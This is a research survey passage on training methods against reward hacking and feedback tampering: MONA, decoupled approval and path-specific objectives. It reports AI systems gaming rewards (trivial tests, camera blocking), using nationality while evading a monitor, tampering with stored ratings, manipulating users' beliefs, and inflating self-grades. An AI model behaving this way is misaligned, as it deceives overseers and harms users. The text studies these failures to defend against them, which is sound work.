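The penalty, by contrast, leaves the path in place and needs a response model to estimate the shift. In one set of simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a recommender trained without the penalty scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users had at the time of each recommendation, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences they started with. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The penalized recommender served users' original preferences better by using the response model to choose its actions.

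## Myopic approval: rewarding each step by an overseer's judgment

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" as an alternative to systems that pursue goals. Such a system has an overseer, whom Christiano called Hugh. The system estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it for a few hours, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones existed.

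The system still optimizes against a human model, but the model covers only how Hugh judges an action beforehand. The designer doesn't have to define a goal that stays correct whatever happens. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. Careless ratings from Hugh would make the system act carelessly, whereas a slightly wrong goal might lead it to work against its users and hide the problem from them.

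The ratings have to reflect how bad an error would be. In one of Christiano's examples, the system thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the system drives across. To make it take the detour, Hugh would have to rate the detour at about 0.99 even when the bridge is sound.

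### From approval to a training method

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) on this idea. It targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behavior its designer would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the system needs at least two steps to earn that reward, such as blocking a camera and then scoring twice.

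Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a$ that maximizes the expected return. In state $s_i$, with $T$ as the last step, that is

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right].$$

Myopic optimization drops the sum and keeps only $r(s_i, a)$. A system trained this way would ignore useful preparation, such as fetching a key before trying a door, unless the preparation earned something immediately. MONA therefore adds a second term:

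$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule, a model trained on human ratings, or a language model with a list of principles. The overseer may also ask the system to justify an action, although Farquhar and colleagues note that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The approval must not depend on the action's observed consequences.

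In practice, the researchers run the policy on a whole task and then split the recording into single steps. They add the overseer's approval to each step's reward and update the policy as if each step were a complete task, so a reward at the fifth step never reinforces the action at the second.

In a post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish between foresight that comes from the reward and foresight that comes from optimization. MONA uses only the first. The system can still carry out long plans, provided the overseer sees the point of each step. They prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

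The first of these results also shows that MONA prevents multi-step hacking only when the overseer would not foresee the hack's reward or would not count it as a benefit. If the reward is wrong, the best policy under it may be a hack, and approval calculated exactly from that reward would train the agent to hack even with a horizon of one step.

### What the system can still influence

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. In ordinary training, the diagram has a path from the current action through every later state to every later reward. MONA leaves later rewards out of the current action's score, so the agent has an incentive to control only the state the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

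Approval stays on the list because it depends on what the overseer can see and believe at that moment, so a single action can still mislead the overseer. For example, Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, since a flattering answer earns its rating in one step. Harmful therapy advice arose the same way in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

The choice of overseer therefore matters as much as the horizon. When the reader clicks impulsively on a gossip item at night, the click comes within one step, so shortening the horizon changes nothing. Approval would help if it came from someone who judges the item better than she does when clicking at night, such as an editor or the reader herself the next morning, thinking about the item in general.

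Farquhar and colleagues consider it progress if only single-step hacking remains. They argue that people can evaluate one action more easily than a long sequence, and that a single action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. Designers can also make steps small enough to limit what each one does. These arguments are more convincing for an agent that operates a computer than for one that talks to people. A single chatbot reply is a small step by most measures, but it can persuade a user to stop taking a medicine.

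### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and had only two steps.

In the first setting, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second language model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code depends on how many of these tests it passes. To leave room for improvement, the researchers instructed the model to act as a bad programmer. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

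After about 500 training steps, the systems under ordinary training were writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one system tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Systems trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but their code did better on held-out tests. Systems under both methods tried the trivial-test strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Systems trained with MONA did sometimes write code that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA doesn't prevent that hack because it takes place within the second step, but a penalty on long code kept it from being the best strategy.

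In the second setting, the model summarizes a made-up loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any discussion of nationality. In the constructed data, cash flow indicates the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicates it 100% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a system that relies on cash flow can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

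In five runs of each method, ordinary training exceeded this limit and MONA came close to it. The monitor almost never objected to either. To test whether the systems used nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The score under ordinary training fell sharply, while the score under MONA stayed the same. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The system under ordinary training still used nationality without mentioning it, so the monitor's penalty did not cause it to hide its reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

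The third setting is the camera game that Heath later reused. The system moves around a grid of 16 squares and is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The system gains one point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so it scores higher by blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes than by pushing in only one. The researchers varied the horizon from one step to the full 50. They calculated the approval from a policy that plays as intended, then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight.

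With a horizon of one step, the system did not cheat, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the system needed a longer horizon to play well, but even with a lot of noise, it could play well without cheating at some horizon. With no approval at all, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though it cheated less than with very noisy approval. When training started from a policy that always cheated, MONA trained the cheating away in about as many steps as it took to learn the game from scratch. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for cheating rather than just keeping the system from discovering it.

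The camera game is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the researchers already knew the correct reward and calculated the approval from it. A designer who had that reward could use it directly. The two language-model settings are closer to real use, since their step-by-step rewards left out something important, but they can't show how well MONA would do on long tasks.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

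Overseers are slow, so a designer might prefer to automate their judgment of each action's later effects. The designer could have a frozen copy of a model, which no longer learns, finish the task after each action, and use the reward the copy earns as the approval for that action. This resembles decoupled approval, and it stops the system from coordinating with its future self.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task, and multi-step reward hacking returned. The system learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide based on nationality. Although the frozen model could not adapt to the system, it in effect served as a response model, and training found the summaries that exploited it.

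Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They used the second in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Approves only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the system continues, without watching it do so | Approves only plans that the overseer can follow |
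| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will earn reward and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The system can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the system finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Lets the system finish the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

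The learned approval that Heath tested produced no cheating but little intended behavior. It used two small classifiers, one predicting how likely an action was to belong to intended play and the other how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. Training the second classifier requires examples of known cheating, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize cheating.

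No run with learned approval went back to frequent cheating, including those with a horizon of four steps, though most configurations had only one run. Heath suggests that, besides the training being short, the approval may have been too weak to teach the system anything. The comparison figures for ordinary training and exact approval came from Google DeepMind's released results, so Heath's work is only a partial replication.

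### Feedback after simulated outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite remedy in *RLHS*. They argue that the overseer's foresight is the weak point, because the system's statements can change it. A customer who has just heard that a television has 8K resolution will rate the advice highly, whether or not the claim is true. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, first simulates what the customer would buy and how it would turn out, then collects a rating.

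Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, including the product, and $U(s,z)$ the expected value to the customer of what they go on to do. In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

In both cases, the conversation affects what the customer buys. In the first, it also affects the customer's beliefs $b$ about the product, so the chatbot can raise its rating by exaggerating. In the second, the facts come from a separate world model $P$ that doesn't take the conversation as input. The world model can be wrong, but the chatbot can't gain by using the conversation to cause errors in it.

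Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot saw the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement had a utility of −1. The utility of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger Llama model played the customer and gave the ratings. Ratings given before the outcome rose during training while utility fell below zero, but ratings and utility both rose when the ratings were given after a simulated outcome.

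The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They gave one rating from 1 to 5 immediately and another after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
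|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although the dishonest one left its customers far worse off. An overseer with only those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence that feedback based on foresight can fail within a single interaction, at least when the person giving it has to rely on the system for the facts.

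Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues' method addresses a single-step problem but makes multi-step problems more likely. Once the overseer sees outcomes, training rewards any sequence of actions that leads to an outcome the overseer likes, including steps the overseer would have rejected if they had understood them. Farquhar and colleagues regard the frozen-model result as an example of this failure. They would keep the feedback based on foresight and use other methods to help overseers judge single steps. In the shop, for instance, an overseer who could see the product data would catch a false claim about resolution without waiting for the purchase.

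The task determines which danger matters more. The shop example involves one decision and a requirement that is easy to check, so outcomes are informative and there is little opportunity for a longer scheme. The case for hindsight is weaker when the interaction can change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that rating everything by a person's final preferences can reward manipulation even with a horizon of one step. In their example, Bob would look back as a conspiracy theorist and be pleased with the conspiracy content. Liang and colleagues define utility with fixed preferences, and their participants worked from assigned requirements, so neither the theory nor the study covers preferences that change.

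Overseers can also see part of the outcome. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a critic asked whether an agent trained with MONA to use a computer would just learn actions that look good to its judges and accomplish nothing. One reply recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. If the task was to book a table and the overseer mistakenly approved a click on the restaurant's menu, they could see the wrong page and approve going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

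### How the horizon affects influence

MONA relies on a short horizon to remove incentives, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine when that works for influence on people's preferences. They describe three effects of changing the horizon, two of which favor a short one. If a kind of influence takes ten steps, a system with a horizon of five can't carry it out during training. Influence may also be possible within the horizon but not worth its initial cost. If influencing someone loses $c$ points at first and gains $g$ points at each later step, it pays over a horizon of $H$ steps when

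$$g(H-1) > c.$$

For Bob, both numbers are 100, so the threshold is two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon creates an incentive to cause the change.

The third effect favors a long horizon. Clickbait gets more clicks today, but it disappoints readers, who then trust the recommender less and click less. Suppose a misleading headline gains $g$ clicks at once and loses $\ell$ clicks at every later step. Showing it pays when

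$$g > \ell(H-1).$$

If a clickbait headline gains one click at first and then loses a tenth of a click at each later step, it yields a net gain over any horizon shorter than 11 steps. A completely myopic recommender would therefore choose clickbait every time. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

No single horizon removes both incentives. In the two examples, a horizon of one protects Bob but encourages clickbait, while a horizon of 20 discourages clickbait but makes converting Bob worthwhile. Looking further ahead can also reduce reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which a system that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

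The approval term can account for long-term effects that a system with a short horizon would otherwise ignore. An editor who expects clickbait to erode readers' trust can rate it low enough to offset the reward for the extra click. But this works only for harms the editor anticipates. If approval comes from readers at the moment they click, the system will favor clickbait again.

### What myopic approval gives up

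The main drawback is that the system can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. The system can still surpass people by working faster and on a larger scale, or by finding a new strategy and explaining convincingly why it would work.

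MONA will also tend to score lower than ordinary training on the reward that designers measure, because it does not maximize total reward. In the coding experiment, a developer who looked only at the measured reward would have chosen the system that wrote trivial tests. To see MONA's advantage, developers need a better evaluation that was not used in training, and they may not have one for the tasks where they most need it.

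Designers also have to choose how large to make each step. In a version of the camera game where blocking the camera took more boxes, the system could have a longer horizon without cheating. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes has to guess cautiously. For a very capable system, the largest safe step might be very small, and the overseer would then have to make many more judgments.

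A myopic objective does not guarantee myopic behavior. Steps that each look good to the overseer could still add up to a hack, and training loops around the myopic one can restore longer-term incentives. Farquhar and colleagues also take seriously Richard Ngo's argument that a system might reason about its own future and choose an action now that commits its later selves to a plan.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in early 2025 not to train their current systems with MONA. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it caused catastrophic harm, and they recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some, because ordinary training against such a monitor can teach a system to avoid detection. They expected MONA to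 become necessary, though not sufficient, once systems could hack their rewards in ways developers could not detect or correct.

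## Decoupled approval: feedback on an action other than the one taken

A system trained with MONA can still gain approval by influencing the overseer who is about to rate its action. In 2020, before MONA, Uesato and colleagues proposed a way to remove part of that incentive. Their method also uses approval and a horizon of one step, but the overseer rates a different action from the one the system carries out.

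### Feedback that an action can corrupt

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating and trains on the answers. The assistant could raise its ratings by being more useful. It could also raise them by making the user easier to please or, in AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's version in the Alignment Newsletter, by rewriting the file that stores the answers. Uesato and colleagues call any such interference with the feedback "tampering".

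Their formal model separates the overseer's true feedback from what the learner receives. In state $s$, the system asks about an action $k$, the query, and the overseer's true approval of it is $\delta(s,k)$. Meanwhile the system takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$. The learner receives $c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$, where the corruption function $c$ can change the rating. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) applies this model to the assistant. The corruption there is the gap between the preferences the user reports and the idealized preferences they had before any manipulation, so manipulating the user's preferences counts as corruption, just as altering the rating in a file does.

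No learner can cope with every possible corruption of its reward signal, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any true reward $R$ and any corruption, there is another possible world in which the true reward is $1-R$ and a different corruption produces the same observations. The learner can't distinguish the two worlds with any amount of data, and a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. In their example, a house robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. It can't tell whether water has short-circuited its reward sensor or the shower really is the best place to be.

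Uesato and colleagues therefore assume a simple kind of corruption, which adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the system asks about:

$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

The amount $c_{s'}$ can depend on the action taken, because that action leads to $s'$, but not on the query. A button that adds ten points to every rating would satisfy this assumption.

### Separating the query from the action

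An overseer could keep actions from corrupting their own ratings by giving each rating before the system acts. But the system would then have to stop and wait at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect and lets the overseer answer later. Its policy-gradient version, DA-PG, repeats five steps:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ from the policy and, separately, a query $k$ from the same policy.
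3. Carry out $a$, which moves the world to $s'$.
4. Receive the possibly corrupted rating of the query, $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
5. Update the policy's parameters $\theta$, using a small step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

The gradient in the last step points in the direction that makes $k$ more likely, so a high rating makes the policy choose $k$ more often. The action $a$ gets no credit for the rating, even if $a$ corrupted it. If $k$ and $a$ were always the same action, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

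A corrupted rating can still reinforce the wrong action on a single step. Uesato and colleagues prove that these errors cancel on average. Because the system draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the corruption is independent of the query, and the expected update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

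The final factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Only the true approval remains. With ordinary coupled feedback, the split in the first equation does not hold, because the corruption depends on the action that the update reinforces.

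Learning from feedback about something other than the current action predates decoupled approval. Christiano's approval-directed agents could learn this way, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues considered feedback about states unrelated to the current one. Drawing the query from the current policy helps because the overseer then spends time on choices the system is likely to make.

### A choice between working and tampering

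Suppose a system can either work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to any rating given. In coupled learning, working is rated 1 and tampering is rated 10, so the system learns to tamper. With decoupling, the action taken and the action rated are chosen separately. This gives four combinations, which are equally likely if the policy chooses each action half the time.

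| Action carried out | Action rated | True approval | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

The ratings average 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so the difference equals the true gap of 1. This also holds when the two actions aren't equally likely. If the system tampers with probability $q$, the averages are $1 + 10q$ for working and $10q$ for tampering.

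The overseer in this example doesn't need to know that tampering corrupts the feedback. Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that an overseer only has to avoid rewarding tampering. When asked about rewriting the file, the user needs to notice that this wouldn't help the assistant do its job, but doesn't need to realize that it would falsify the ratings.

The cancellation makes learning slower. Each rating in the table includes either 0 or 10 extra points at random, which gives a standard deviation of 5, while the true difference between the actions is 1. A learner that averaged the ratings would need about 200 for each action before the difference was twice its standard error, compared with one for each action without corruption.

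### The correction in Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In their version, DA-QL, each rating changes only the estimate for the queried action. Drawing the query separately is not enough here, because the policy changes during training. When the policy favors tampering, the system is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Ratings of tampering therefore tend to arrive when the feedback is corrupt, which inflates the estimated value of tampering.

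Suppose the system in the example tampers 90% of the time in one half of training and 10% in the other. Then 82% of its queries about tampering occur at steps where it actually tampers, compared with 18% of its queries about working. The plain average of the ratings is 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for working, even though the action and the query were independent at every step.

An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query, so that rare queries count for more. Both halves of training then count equally for each action, and the averages return to 5 and 6. DA-PG doesn't need this correction because its gradient already divides by the query's probability.

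Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times on a small problem, again with an approval of 1 or 0 and a corruption of 10. With the correction, 98 runs favored the right action on more than 80% of steps, compared with 15 without it and none with coupled feedback.

### Persuading the overseer of one thing

The proof depends on query-independence, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. In the earlier example, tampering added 10 points to the rating of every action, and this did no harm. Suppose instead that tampering adds 3 points, but only to ratings of tampering. With an even policy, the average rating is then 1 for working and 1.5 for tampering, so training reinforces tampering.

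How much harm it does depends on how often the system already tampers. If it tampers with probability $q$, the average rating of tampering is $3q$, which exceeds 1 only when $q$ is above one third. At 10%, tampering averages 0.3 against 1 for not tampering, so training makes tampering rarer still. Coupled learning would compare ratings of 3 and 1 instead, and would reinforce tampering at any value of $q$. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval can keep working as long as the policy rarely chooses such "self-aggrandizing" actions, but they have not proved it. A larger bonus also means that less tampering is needed to erase the difference in ratings. With a bonus of 100 points, tampering 1% of the time would be enough.

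Persuasion can be of either type. Flattery might put an overseer in a generous mood that raises every rating by about the same amount, and decoupling would cancel that. But persuasion usually concerns a particular subject. If a chatbot convinces its overseer that missing a dose of medicine is harmless, advice to skip the medicine will get higher ratings, but a soup recipe will be rated as before. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that persuades users that the services easiest to automate matter most, a belief that favors the actions easiest for the assistant.

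An overseer can also stay persuaded after the conversation ends. They then add 3 points to every later rating of tampering, whatever the system is doing at the time. The averages move to 1 and 3, and drawing the query separately no longer helps.

Decoupled approval protects the file that stores the ratings much better than it protects the overseer's beliefs. An overseer has to read a reply to rate it, so a persuasive reply can raise its own rating even if the chatbot never sends it.

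### Apples, blocks and tampering in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the current rating. The system can push or carry the blocks, which changes the rating it receives. Moving one block corrupts only the next rating, while moving the other corrupts every rating for the rest of the episode.

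In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points, which ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The approval came from a neural network that had learned the value of each action from the true rewards and was not designed to discourage tampering.

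| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning (DA-QL) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient (DA-PG) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards that the system could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

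Under standard training, the system went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. With Q-learning, replacing its rewards with approval and shortening its horizon to one step reduced tampering from 78% to 26%. Systems trained this way gathered apples as intended and tampered only when their route took them past the blocks, because they had no incentive to seek the blocks out.

Decoupling reduced tampering further, to 12% with Q-learning and from 18% to 6% with policy gradients. The 6% rate matches that of the system with secure rewards, which could gain nothing by moving the blocks. Of the 66-percentage-point drop in tampering with Q-learning, myopic approval accounts for 52 points and decoupling for 14. Decoupling also raised the return with Q-learning. With policy gradients, the return rose by 0.3, which is too small to mean much because returns varied by up to 1 point between runs.

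How much decoupling adds to myopic approval depends on the task. Myopic approval may be enough if every opportunity to tamper is far from the route the system would take anyway. In Seek-Avoid, another REALab task, the approval network had learned to avoid tampering, and systems trained on approval tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes with or without decoupling, compared with 68% under standard training. Decoupling made a larger difference in 1,000 small random problems where the corruption was larger than the rewards. DA-PG reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while coupled approval did so in 35%.

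Decoupling should matter more for systems in which a single action, such as sending an instruction to another program, has large effects, because one such action can start a sequence of tampering. Kumar and colleagues add that tampering is harder to avoid when the task involves talking to the overseer than when it involves moving objects. A chatbot would therefore need decoupling more than an apple gatherer would, although query-independence is less plausible for the chatbot.

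These results average only two training runs per method, although the researchers measured each trained system over thousands of episodes. The differences in tampering are larger than the variation between runs, which was less than 3 percentage points for the approval methods. A more serious limitation is that the approval was simulated and accurate, so the experiments test whether decoupling protects good feedback but not whether people can provide it.

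### What the method asks of an overseer

Judging an action that nobody carries out is harder than judging one whose effects are visible, because the overseer has to imagine what would have happened. Ideally, the rating would also reflect what the system is likely to do next. For example, an opening move that only a skilled player could exploit should get a lower rating when a beginner makes it, and the rating should rise as the beginner improves. The network in the experiments rated actions as if the system would play well afterward, and Uesato and colleagues doubt that people would find it natural to adjust their ratings as the system improves.

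The method also needs many ratings. Training ran for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier systems that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, partly by also learning from unrated experience. Letting people rate larger actions, such as "go to the sensor" instead of each movement, would reduce the number of ratings but make tampering within a single action easier.

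Decoupling can't undo tampering that has already happened. Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter that REALab puts the blocks back after every episode, whereas an assistant that rewrote its own reward program could corrupt all its later training. A system that learns by trial and error may try tampering once before training has taught it anything about the result. Not reinforcing that action keeps the system from repeating it, but that helps little if a single attempt does permanent damage.

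### Related tests with language models

Later work with language models has mostly tested related ideas without drawing a separate query. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes decoupled approval as an especially pure form of process-based feedback, which evaluates individual steps instead of results. In its experiments, models that learned from worked solutions got the final answer wrong on 22.3% of problems, compared with 23.5% for models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Among the correct answers, however, 11.4% rested on faulty reasoning in the first group and 19.8% in the second. This supports feedback on steps but provides little evidence about tampering, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in mathematics, while manipulating a user can easily lead to a good rating.

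Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a more drastic separation, in which a model's grade for its own work has no effect on its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to complete a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. For summaries, the grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on average when it served as the reward, and by about 0.55 when the reward came from an outside measure. The separation therefore removed the inflation that training had caused but left the models' ordinary overconfidence. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might still inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment, even if the grades didn't affect its reward.

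Farquhar and colleagues think decoupled approval is similar to MONA but relies on stronger assumptions. The closest they came to testing it was the loan experiment with a frozen model, in which cheating returned.

Training on human preferences can also violate query-independence without any action in the outside world. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how a model can skew the comparisons that train it. People compare replies that the model wrote and record which one is better, but not why. The reward model learns to predict these choices, so if the better replies also tend to promote a certain brand, it may give higher scores for promoting the brand as well as for quality. Further training then reinforces the brand promotion. Asking people about a separately sampled reply would not solve this problem, because that reply comes from the same model and is just as likely to contain the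 brand name.

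## Path-specific objectives: ignoring reward that comes through changed preferences

Decoupled approval does little to protect an overseer's beliefs, and it needs someone to judge every queried action. Path-specific objectives don't need an overseer. The designer keeps the ordinary reward, such as clicks, and can keep a long planning horizon, but scores each action without counting any reward that comes through a change in the person's preferences. Myopic approval, by comparison, excludes all later rewards, including those that don't depend on changed preferences.

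Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed the method in 2022 for cases where writing a better reward is unrealistic. To reward a recommender for giving its users good political opinions, someone would first have to decide which opinions are good. Their method instead removes the incentive to influence opinions in any direction.

### Delicate state and stability

The method divides the world into a robust part, for which a designer can write a reward, and a delicate part, which is subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm on purpose).

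Farquhar and colleagues list several sources of subtlety. There may be no ethical way to rank the possibilities, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. A clear reward may also be impossible to enforce. If the delicate state is the program that calculates the reward, a system that rewrites the program can remove the penalty for rewriting it. The law may forbid some rewards, such as rewarding a trading system for moving a market price. Sometimes the designer wants a division of roles, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

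Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state is enough only if the state is also stable against actions not aimed at it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. One example of harm from ordinary behavior shows that a state is unstable, but stability is much harder to prove, and they regard it as an empirical matter of degree.

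### Scoring an action with preferences on their default course

Let $U(a, Z)$ be the total reward after action $a$ if the person's preferences follow the course $Z$. Preferences would follow the course $Z_a$ after action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ after some default action $\bar a$. Ordinary training and the path-specific objective then maximize different quantities:

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar a})].$$

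The path-specific score still includes the action's other effects. When an action's rewards come over several steps, the designer also assumes that the system will follow its currently expected policy afterward.

In a causal influence diagram, this means erasing the arrows into later preferences from both the action and the robust state. If the arrows from the robust state remained, an action could still change preferences indirectly, for instance by getting a reader to spend more time on the site. Once no path leads from the decision to the reader's preferences, the system has no control incentive over them.

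The name comes from causal inference, where a path-specific effect is the part of an effect that travels along chosen paths. Here that effect is $U(a, Z_{\bar a}) - U(\bar a, Z_{\bar a})$. The second term is the same for every action $a$, so the designer can drop it without changing which action scores highest.

In an example from a commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post, a recommender plans five suggestions in a row, and the user leaves at the first one she declines. She clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a panda post with probability 0.4, but a single panda post would make her fond enough of pandas to click on every later one. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks, while five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or about 0.97. If the recommender scores the panda series as though her opinion of pandas never changed, the series is worth only 0.4 +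 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.66, so the recommender shows her cats.

### Estimating the default course

Experiments usually can't measure such an effect beyond a single step. Suppose an article keeps a reader on the site longer, and the longer visit brings more clicks and changes her tastes. The objective counts the extra clicks from the longer visit but ignores those from the changed tastes. Computing it therefore requires knowing how a reader would behave if she stayed longer but her tastes developed as if she had left early. A platform can show the article to some readers and not to others, but neither group includes such a reader.

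In a simulator, the designer can run both courses of events and copy the preferences from one into the other. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course.

| Estimate | How the designer fills in the preferences | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates how they would develop under a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system well |
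| State baseline | Applies a rule for how they usually develop from the current state | The designer knows their usual course |
| Fixed state | Holds them at a recorded value | They would change little anyway |

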